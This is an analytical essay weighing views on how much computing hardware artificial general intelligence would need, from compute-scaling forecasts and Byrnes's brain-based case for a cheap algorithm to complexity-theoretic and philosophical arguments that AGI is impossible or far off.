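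Alexander concluded that the method was sound but that one bad parameter had made the result wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had argued that the anchors had no real connection to how anyone would build AGI, and that a new paradigm would probably make the calculation irrelevant. No such paradigm had appeared by early 2026, though Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had complained that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for its most important inputs. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had favoured a respectable-sounding date, and that Cotra would have adjusted other inputs if this one had been higher. Alexander doubted this because there were hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress to choose from.

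Correcting the growth rate does not confirm the estimate of R, which is still a guess. A mistake in R matters little while growth stays at 10.7-fold a year, since each order of magnitude of error shifts the date by only about a year. But growth that fast can't last long. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling from its present rate of almost $40 billion a year, it would pass $2.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI notes that worldwide investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that producing compute even faster would require dramatic economic changes. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) adds that algorithmic progress may slow down too, because researchers need compute for their experiments. If AGI is still several orders of magnitude away when spending levels off, the compute-centred view implies a long wait.

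By the same arithmetic, better algorithms on the 2032 path would have cut the 10³⁵ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP of actual calculation. That is about 300 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and would take Colossus 2 more than six years at its theoretical peak.

GPT-6 Astra's training compute is equivalent to roughly 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, after adjusting for six years of threefold annual gains in algorithmic efficiency. That is about 70 times the lifetime anchor and about 1/150 of the next anchor. If the brain estimate behind the lifetime anchor is roughly right, current methods learn much less efficiently than people do.

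### The evidence of 2026

The most impressive results of the past year are in mathematics. The LessWrong user djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper that uses a counterexample to settle the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the counterexample and that computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

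Patel's sceptic complained that benchmarks mostly tested memorised facts. Memorisation can't explain these proofs, because nobody had written them down before. The proofs are strong evidence that today's methods can produce original work, and so count against the idea that AGI requires a new paradigm.

The proofs are weaker evidence about other intellectual work. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, since a program can check a proof and reward a correct one. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, none met the standard it expects of an employee. The proofs are also weak evidence of how much hardware was necessary, since McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

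Google's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the company's own trend line, and Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's safety report on the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D".

A few weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say something different. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports an interview in which he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. The two accounts may be compatible, since the interview also covered three models that came out after Argon, and AI can help with many steps without speeding up the whole process much. But Google hasn't published a breakdown,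 so its October statement gives the compute-centred view only modest support.

Changes in method have also mattered. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, came out in September 2024. Since then, the leading score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Believers in scale can reasonably reply that reasoning is another way of using compute, on each answer as well as in training.

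### Chinese laboratories

If compute decides who leads, Chinese companies should be far behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. China had about two million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but this total is uncertain because it includes Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million.

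Yet Chinese models trailed American ones by only seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7% performance gap between the two countries' best models, although private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States.

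This is weaker evidence against the compute-centred view than it appears. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a laboratory with equally good algorithms is ten months behind the leader if it has a seventh of the compute, and 16 months behind if it has one twenty-third. A scaling law also predicts a small gap in scores. In the earlier example, where α is 0.05, seven times the compute lowers the removable loss by only 9%.

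The actual lag is still somewhat shorter than these figures suggest, and the usual explanation is that Chinese laboratories borrow from others. They can read published methods, copy designs that have worked elsewhere, and train their models on the outputs of American ones. They also know that a goal is reachable before they spend money on it. If borrowing explains their speed, their record shows that catching up takes less compute than leading, but it doesn't show how much compute it takes to reach a new capability first.

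A Chinese model that took the lead with a fraction of the compute would be much harder to reconcile with this view. From 2023 to the end of 2025, however, every model at the frontier was American. Chan told a US House committee that export controls and limited capital leave Chinese laboratories short of compute. TIME attributes the American lead to a larger share of top talent as well as control of chips, so hardware alone does not explain it.

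Even the Chinese laboratories use very large computers. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it cost $6.4 billion and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about as much computing power as 380,000 RTX 5090 gaming cards.

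## The view that a far cheaper learning algorithm remains to be found

Some researchers think that AI companies are scaling up the wrong algorithm, and that a better one would produce AGI with far less compute. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now studies brain algorithms as a research fellow at Astera, makes the most detailed case for this. He expects that something like one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AGI, and even to train it from scratch.

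### A new paradigm need not be a cheap one

Byrnes claims that AGI needs a new paradigm and that this paradigm will need very little hardware. Many well-known critics of language models make only the first claim.

According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) but won't be a language model. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize for AI reasoning, said in 2024 that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents this as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models.

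Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that AI was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research. He thought that today's models generalise far worse than people do. He added that researchers had developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, on a few dozen chips. But he was talking about the hardware needed to make a discovery, and he expected the new age of research to use big computers too.

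None of these remarks implies that AGI will fit on a gaming graphics card. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems that its author thinks scaling won't solve: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Solving them could reduce or increase the computation AGI needs. For example, an algorithm that learned from a thousandth of the data might do ten thousand times as much calculation on each example, and so ten times as much in total. Byrnes therefore needs a separate argument for low computing requirements, which he bases on the brain.

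### The cortex as an existence proof

No AI can yet found a company and build it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help, an example Byrnes (2025) gives in *Foom & Doom 1*. People can do this, so some algorithm must be able to.

Byrnes thinks this algorithm is mainly in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. In his view, the units all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts from random settings and learns vision, language, movement or reasoning from experience. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and some have built simulations, but only toy ones. A correct and complete theory would let someone build a simulation that does everything a real cortex does. Nobody has built one, so Byrnes concludes that nobody has found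 the theory yet.

His argument would hold even if the cortex were less uniform, because the design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes, a twentieth of the size of the 30-billion-parameter language model described earlier. The genome is too small to list the strengths of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so it can only contain instructions for growing a brain that learns the rest. Evolution also had little time to add anything complicated after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet with the same brain design, humans went on to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah.

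This is good evidence that a compact, general learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that anyone will find it soon, because a short program can be extremely hard to work out from its behaviour.

The argument also assumes that the cortex does something quite different from what today's AI does. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI and thinks machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. The commenter added that several newer network designs match the transformer without doing much better, which suggests that scale matters more than design. If so, there may be no radically better algorithm left to find. Another commenter replied that these designs might all share a limitation of the overall approach.

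Byrnes thinks the main difference is that language models get nearly all their power from imitating human text. Children can develop a grammar without having one to imitate, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a new sign language. A language model trained on text without any grammar would never start producing grammatical sentences. This may be a limitation of imitation rather than of neural networks in general. In 2017, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel found that simulated agents trained to cooperate developed a simple language of their own.

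### From the cortex to one graphics card

In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a PC with one RTX 4090, then Nvidia's top gaming card, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to do innovative science as well as von Neumann. He assumed that engineers would have about three years to refine the algorithm once it was widely known. He also gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such an AGI at a fifth of human speed or faster. Both figures depend on his estimate that the brain does at most about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s of useful computation.

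Byrnes published two corrections in June 2024. He had estimated that an adult brain stores up to 10 gigabytes of information, but raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books. He had also failed to distinguish the useful information in a brain from the larger storage capacity it needs to learn. He kept both probabilities the same because he had left room for errors of this size. But the new upper estimate is about four times the memory of an RTX 4090, so memory is a more serious worry than in his original estimate.

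Byrnes thought that if he was badly wrong, the most likely reason was that researchers would miss an important principle that the brain uses. They might then make up for it by using a thousand times more hardware, or even more than that.

In 2025 Byrnes applied the estimate to training, guessing that the next paradigm would need a thousandth of the training compute that language models were using in 2022. His reference point was GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be 2 × 10²². Even at theoretical peak speed, an RTX 5090 would take three years to do that much calculation, and ten H100s would take 23 days. Byrnes accepts that training on a single gaming card might take many months, and he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. At release prices those would cost $340,000, which a small company could afford.

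He doesn't derive the training figure in detail. He points out that LSTMs, an older type of network, have a different scaling law from transformers, so the scaling law for language models needn't apply to a new paradigm. That removes one reason to expect AGI to need a lot of compute, but it doesn't show that AGI will need little. The argument that it will need little rests almost entirely on the estimate of what the brain computes and the assumption that engineers can match the brain's efficiency.

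### Yudkowsky's home computer

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, saying he wouldn't be surprised if people eventually got AGI to run on a home computer from 1995. He thought a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could probably get AGI to run on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. A typical home computer in 1995 ran at perhaps 10⁸ FLOP/s, roughly a millionth of the speed of an RTX 4090.

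Yudkowsky was talking about the limits of human ingenuity, and thought it might take a hundred or a thousand years to get close to them. So even if he is right, the first AGI could still fill a data centre.

This view has little published support. Byrnes looked for a written justification in 2023 and found none, though he attributes to Yudkowsky a general belief that the brain is extremely inefficient. Perhaps the best evidence for that belief comes from games. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2018 that chess had seemed to require all of a person's intelligence, yet a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play it far better than people. Christiano found it conceivable that a system as smart as a crow, but designed for science, could beat humans at science too.

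Unlike chess, which has a small board and fixed rules, science draws on a great deal of knowledge about the world. A 286 can use at most 16 megabytes of memory, and Byrnes doubts that this could hold enough knowledge for a human-level mind. Many home computers in 1995 had no more memory than that, although they also had hard disks. Another critic noted that processing live video alone would take more operations per second than a 286 can perform. Nobody knows how little computation intelligence requires, so Yudkowsky could be right about 1995, but there is no good reason to choose that date over 2005 or 2015.

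### Thirty person-years

Byrnes also guesses that the new paradigm will need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years of research in the *AI 2027* scenario. He expects the transition to take two years at most, and possibly no time at all if it happens within a single training run. These figures exclude the earlier work needed to make the paradigm look relevant, which he thinks is most of the job. In 2025 he expected superintelligence in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050.

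Byrnes's main reason is that a system that doesn't imitate people has to work everything out for itself. He compares it to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Most of the work went into reaching the level of a skilled human, and going far beyond that took very little more. He argues that anything that could keep such a system below superintelligence would also have prevented it from doing impressive intellectual work at all.

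He also thinks there would be many easy ways to improve the basic algorithm once it works. Developers could add more neurons, run the system faster, or make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could consult about 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would make much more sense to someone who already knew roughly how the brain works.

If he is right, AGI could appear on small hardware before anyone thought of scaling it up. Investors would have no reason to spend billions on a method that had not yet done anything useful, and its developers wouldn't need the money.

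### Greenblatt's slower and costlier path

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, set out the most detailed objection in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He expects people to find weaker and less efficient versions of any new paradigm first and run them on huge clusters, perhaps in combination with language models. He thinks somebody would use a much bigger computer to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research, and would do so more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

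In his view, a simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but researchers still needed many years to develop them. He thinks the slow step for a brain-like paradigm would be raising its efficiency from a thousandth of the brain's to the brain's level.

Greenblatt also disputes the lesson Byrnes draws from games. Programs took many years to go from ordinary to superhuman play at chess and Go, and AlphaZero itself needed much more compute for superhuman play than for ordinary play. Greenblatt estimates that a skilled player is about 2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely players' abilities vary) above the median player, and that a strongly superhuman program is about 7.5 above the median. AlphaZero gained 2 to 4 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute, so going from skilled to strongly superhuman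 play took something like 30 to 300 times more compute.

For AI in general, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 per tenfold increase in compute around the level of top humans. If that rate held across the whole gap, crossing it would take nearly 40,000 times more compute. One gaming card might then be enough to train a skilled AI, while training a superintelligence in the same time would take nearly 40,000 cards.

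Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether developers could combine the new paradigm with imitation. Greenblatt thinks that even a brain-like system would do better with 10²⁶ FLOP of training on the best human data, which would make an early version useful sooner. Byrnes replies that imitation would hinder understanding, just as it would if a brain module made a person repeat a puzzling remark instead of asking what it meant. He expects any such hybrid to be no better than a language model. Greenblatt has the stronger position, because a single workable combination would be enough to prove him right.

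Another commenter questioned the idea that the algorithm does nothing impressive until it is almost complete. Each small step in evolution has to be useful, so the brain may rely on something like 20 separate innovations. Researchers who found only some of them might get an AGI that was very expensive to run, or one no more capable than an unskilled worker. A third commenter answered that engineers needn't follow evolution's order, since someone copying a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that it doesn't work until the last piece is in place.

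In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes argues that researchers usually get close to the best achievable efficiency quickly once they know what they are trying to do, and that the history of language models supports this. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer add up to less than a factor of ten. He expects the next paradigm to improve even faster, because experiments would take so little compute, but admits that such analogies aren't strong evidence.

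Greenblatt's objection makes the figure of 0 to 30 person-years hard to believe, but it weakens the claim about hardware less. A method a thousand times less efficient than Byrnes expects would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the same as GPT-4. A thousand H100s could do that in about eight months at their theoretical peak speed. The first AGI would then probably come from a well-funded company, and cheaper versions could follow as the algorithm improved.

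### Why nobody has found it, and the Riemann hypothesis

One objection, which Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that if a much better paradigm existed, someone would surely have found it by now, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with huge profit potential, but gives a few examples of ideas that people could have had much earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. These aren't very close parallels, because far fewer people were trying to improve suitcases than are now trying to improve AI.

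Byrnes's best-known comparison was with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A proof would bring a million dollars and lasting fame, but by 2025 nobody had found one. He took this to show that an answer can go undiscovered for a long time without being complicated, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. They released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day, as Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

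The proof supports the first half of the analogy. Mathematicians could have found a proof at any time in 167 years, but generations of them missed it despite strong incentives to look. A few decades of AI research without finding a learning algorithm that needs little compute are therefore only weak evidence that none exists. People are also poor judges of how close a discovery is. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment in which Yudkowsky noted that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

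So far, the proof doesn't support the idea that the answer may be simple. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages. Alpöge bets that most of it is unnecessary, so somebody may still find a short version.

It also weakens another of Byrnes's arguments, that language models would help find the new paradigm only as ordinary research tools, much like a search engine. Claude acted more like a collaborator on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge guided the search, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

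If AI can search for learning algorithms as well as it searches for proofs, each further year without finding an algorithm that needs little hardware will count more heavily against Byrnes's view. But a computer can check every step of a proof, while researchers have to train a learning algorithm to find out whether it works. This training would be quick and inexpensive if he is right about the hardware. However, he also thinks the algorithm will look unimpressive until it is nearly finished, in which case early tests would give little sign of which ideas were worth pursuing.

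### Whether language models will get there first

A more compute-efficient paradigm would matter less if language models reached AGI before anyone found it. Byrnes doesn't believe they will, though he said in 2025 that he wouldn't argue for this view. His partial reason is that imitation quickly brings a model up to the level of existing human knowledge, but that it is unclear how to go much further.

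He developed this in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). He argued that reinforcement learning (RL) makes models much better at tasks companies care about but changes them far less than pretraining does. He contrasted this with AlphaZero, which went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go within 72 hours of training. In the comments, he still held that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models cannot, "not now and not ever".

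When Byrnes wrote in the summer of 2026, AI had already settled several open problems in mathematics. He argued that mathematicians could quickly understand such results with the concepts they already had, so the models hadn't built a new body of knowledge as AlphaZero had. This argument is harder to apply to the Riemann proof, which mathematicians can't yet follow. That may only be because the proof is so long and comes as computer code, but it could also contain ideas that are new to them. Until someone has worked through it, the proof is a reason to be less confident in Byrnes's view, but not a clear refutation.

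His claim is difficult to test because, as he admits, he finds it hard to turn the supposed limitation into concrete predictions about what language models will be unable to do. He is confident that they won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours and settle the galaxy, but they could fall well short of that and still do all the intellectual work that people do.

### How long a new paradigm might take

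Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean that AGI is far away. People who think AGI needs one often conclude that it does. One commenter on Byrnes's essay found the need for a new paradigm reassuring, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its core algorithm.

He bases his estimate on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, if t years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than x further years for the next one is

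t / (t + x)

The transformer appeared nine years ago, in 2017, so the formula gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine, by 2035. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives an advance as big as that a 25% chance of arriving within about five years and a 50% chance within 16. He treats these waiting times as upper bounds, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI may soon contribute to the research itself.

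The same formula gives a 10% chance of waiting more than 81 years for a breakthrough comparable to the transformer. The result also depends on which past breakthrough seems comparable. AGI might need several breakthroughs, and the wait could be much longer if each of the six unsolved problems on the Effective Altruism Forum required its own. Alexander's estimate is better as a reason not to rule out an early date than as a forecast.

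He also expects a new paradigm to take effect quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the big computers now exist. He thinks that if language models stopped improving, companies would spend a few months trying ideas they already had, then continue scaling with whichever worked.

Alexander's median dates of 2035 and 2042 fall within Byrnes's range. But Alexander expects the new paradigm to run in the same data centres as the old one, while Byrnes expects it to come from people experimenting with small models, who may never need a data centre.

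## The view that AGI is impossible or very far off

People who want to scale up language models and people who expect a more efficient algorithm both assume that AGI is within reach. Those who doubt it make three different claims. Some think AGI is impossible in principle, because no computer program, however large, could do what a mind does. Others accept that such a program could exist but think finding it would take more computation than anyone could ever supply. A third group thinks AGI is possible on realistic machines but decades away, because nobody yet knows how to build it.

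### A proof that learning to behave like people is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most rigorous attempt to prove the second claim. They argue that engineers could not create AGI by machine learning. They don't claim that it is impossible in principle, because they accept that thinking is a form of computation.

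They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of how people behave in them. She has to find a program that behaves roughly as people do. A string of n bits describes each situation s. Out of a fixed set B of possible behaviours, people might show only some, B_s, in that situation. The program A succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

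The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If there are four possible responses and people would give only one of them, guessing works 25% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d.

Ingenia also has several advantages. Her data contain no errors or bias, and she may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She doesn't have to succeed every time. She knows that a suitable program exists and is short enough to fit in her computer's memory.

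Even so, the theorem rules out any method that solves her problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. Problems without such a method are called intractable. If the number of steps doubled with every added bit, a 100-bit input would take about 10³⁰ steps, or 27 years on the Colossus 2 data centre at one operation per step. A 110-bit input would take 27,000 years, and a single photograph contains millions of bits. The theorem doesn't give the exact rate of growth, but van Rooij and colleagues conclude that situations of real-world complexity would need an astronomical amount of time and data.

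The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets strings of bits, each labelled yes or no, and must tell which of two cases holds. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could run it several times on the puzzle's examples, test the resulting programs on fresh examples, and see whether the best one beat a coin toss. That would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

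All this assumes that the hardest problems in a large class called NP cannot be solved quickly, even by a computer that can make random choices. Nearly all experts believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that gets human behaviour wrong in exponentially many situations. The Dutch trade magazine Computable reported the result as showing that there will never be enough computing power to create AGI with machine learning.

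### Learners that exploit structure

Guerzhoy (2024) makes the main objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The labels in Hirahara's puzzle can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate. Human behaviour is one highly structured pattern. For example, a chess player's moves obey the rules of chess. The proof shows that every fast learning method fails on some pattern, which computer scientists already knew. It doesn't show that these methods all fail on human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves note that the puzzle has "no special connection to human cognition".

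Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work if one replaced "AGI" with recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but a neural network learned to do that in 2012. The proof would even show that no program could feasibly learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

That network succeeded partly because its design suited natural images. Computer scientists call such a built-in preference for some patterns over others an inductive bias. A learner with the wrong bias may fail on a problem that another learner solves easily. To prove that AGI is out of reach, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that no feasible learner has a bias that suits human behaviour.

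One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody can predict from examples, such as encrypting messages with a secret key. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for such things, and that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out the key, no learner will predict the encrypted messages, but another person couldn't either.

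Van Rooij and colleagues require an AI system to do only slightly better than chance, and this low bar also makes their conclusion harder to defend. A language model with a perplexity of 4 gives the next token of human text a typical probability of one in four, whereas random guessing from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would be right one time in 100,000. Writing text is only one kind of behaviour, but the model does far better than chance at it. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that AI systems look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. That may be true, but passing a rigorous test is far harder than doing slightly better than chance.

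*10 quick takes about AGI* objects more broadly that complexity theory mainly describes how fully general solutions behave in the limit, and so has no practical bearing on what AI can do. This is slightly overstated, since intractability often causes practical trouble. But a theorem about how difficulty grows with problem size doesn't establish how hard a problem of a particular size will be.

Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in the journal that published the proof. His objection succeeds because the proof lacks the step that would connect its theorem to people, though he doesn't claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour.

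### Whether the proof would rule out people too

If no method could learn human-like behaviour from examples in a feasible time, it would be hard to explain how children do it. The natural answer is that evolution has given children brains with an inductive bias that suits the task. Engineers can build biases into their systems too, so a defender of the proof would then have to explain how evolution found the right bias.

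Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that anyone who thinks ordinary physical processes produced human beings faces a dilemma. If producing creatures that use language as people do is intractable, then either the NP problems thought to be hard have fast solutions, or human intelligence was an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy finds the first option easier to believe. It is easier still to reject the assumption that producing intelligence is intractable.

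Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that Ingenia has to match the behaviour of an existing species, which evolution never had to do. This is a fair reply, but it also makes the theorem less relevant to AGI, which has to do the work that people do but needn't behave like them.

A good design can also be hard to find. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* gives the example of guessing that the most famous competitor will win. This rule works well where fame correlates with winning, but an adaptive process wouldn't necessarily discover it. The human brain shows that a good learner is possible, but not that a search would find one quickly. Cotra estimated the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons at 10⁴¹ FLOP, which would take Colossus 2 about two trillion years. Repeating evolution by brute force is therefore infeasible, though engineers can avoid most of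 that work by studying what evolution produced.

Even if the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would limit only the search for an AGI program. Van Rooij and colleagues show that finding the program would be intractable even if the program itself ran fast. Their proof is compatible with hardware-light AGI in the weaker sense, a finished system that runs on a small machine. The stronger claim, that small hardware could also train the system, would fail if training meant learning human behaviour from examples alone. Someone who copied the brain's learning algorithm would start with information that Ingenia doesn't have.

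### Minds as complex systems

The claim that AGI is impossible in principle is older. The physicist Roger Penrose based one version on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their minds can't simply be running a computer program. Critics usually reply that mathematicians make mistakes and can't be sure their own reasoning is consistent. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose allows that the mind may compute in some broader sense, but not in a way an ordinary computer could reproduce. Even if Penrose is right, some other kind of machine might therefore achieve AGI, and it could be as small as a brain.

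Landgrebe and Smith (2022) give the most detailed recent version of this view in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer.

They use "complex system" to mean a system with many parts whose behaviour depends on a long history, not just its last few states, and for which averaging over past observations loses information. Past training data are therefore a poor guide to what such a system will do next, and small errors in a model of it grow exponentially. Their examples include turbulent fluids and human conversation. They compare building an AGI to building a perpetual motion machine.

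Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". They give reasons to think that no known mathematics can fully model a complex system, but they need to show that no mathematics ever could. They offer no proof of this comparable to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They say that a solution would require a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and cite eminent physicists who thought this impossible. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

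Rapaport also doubts that an AGI needs a perfect model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides, which human drivers don't have. People get by with partial models of the world, and he suggests that a mind that tried to take account of everything couldn't act.

Weather forecasting shows the difference between predicting a complex system and imitating one. Nobody can predict the wind in Paris a month from now, because small errors grow too quickly, but a computer can still simulate realistic storms. Similarly, an AGI would only have to say something sensible itself, not predict what a particular person will say next.

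Landgrebe and Smith also argued that nobody could collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They still make mistakes, as people do, but their success is strong evidence that a machine can use language well without a complete mathematical theory of it.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about how to define intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith favour the philosopher Max Scheler's definition, the ability of a living organism to respond suddenly and appropriately to a new situation, without trial and error. If intelligence requires being alive, no computer will ever qualify, whatever work it can do. If Landgrebe and Smith are also right that computers can't do the work expected of AGI, then AGI won't run on any amount of digital hardware, let alone a gaming card.

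### Abilities that language models lack

The third claim, that AGI is decades away, depends on evidence about what current systems can't do. The critic who gave AGI less than one chance in a thousand of arriving by 2032 requires it to match people in learning from few examples, reliability, coping with new situations, and originality. Other sceptics also require continual learning, the ability to gain lasting knowledge and skills through experience, as a new employee does.

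They distrust benchmarks because most have answers that a program can mark, which leaves out a lot of real work. Developers can also pay people to write training examples that fix a model's embarrassing failures one at a time. This raises scores without making the model any better at handling the unexpected.

This criticism was reasonable in 2025, but part of it is now out of date. The critic wrote that language models had not produced a single new scientific or theoretical insight. AI has since settled dozens of well-known mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, so the claim is false, at least in mathematics. These results also show that models can handle some problems that don't resemble anything in their training data.

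The critic also cited Apple researchers, who found that telling models how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, did not improve their performance. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis required exact reasoning on a vastly larger scale, but a program checked every line, so the proof doesn't show that models reason as accurately without such checks.

Another claim was that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, mostly fail. In spring 2026, METR measured an 80% success rate on three-hour software tasks, which refutes that claim for software. Reliability is still a problem, though, since few employers would accept an expert who failed at one job in five. Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work and none passed, which also suggests that they are unreliable.

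The critic's doubts about economic value have held up less well. They relied partly on a METR study in which an AI assistant made programmers 19% less productive. The more recent evidence of faster research at Anthropic counts against those doubts, although Google reported no significant speed-up of its own.

AI systems are still weak at learning from little data. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words. The small model in the earlier example was trained on ten trillion tokens, over 30,000 times as much text. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because people also learn by seeing and acting, and start with a brain shaped by evolution. But the gap also exists outside text. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, needed far more practice than any person to reach the level of top players, and had to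 begin by imitating a large collection of human games.

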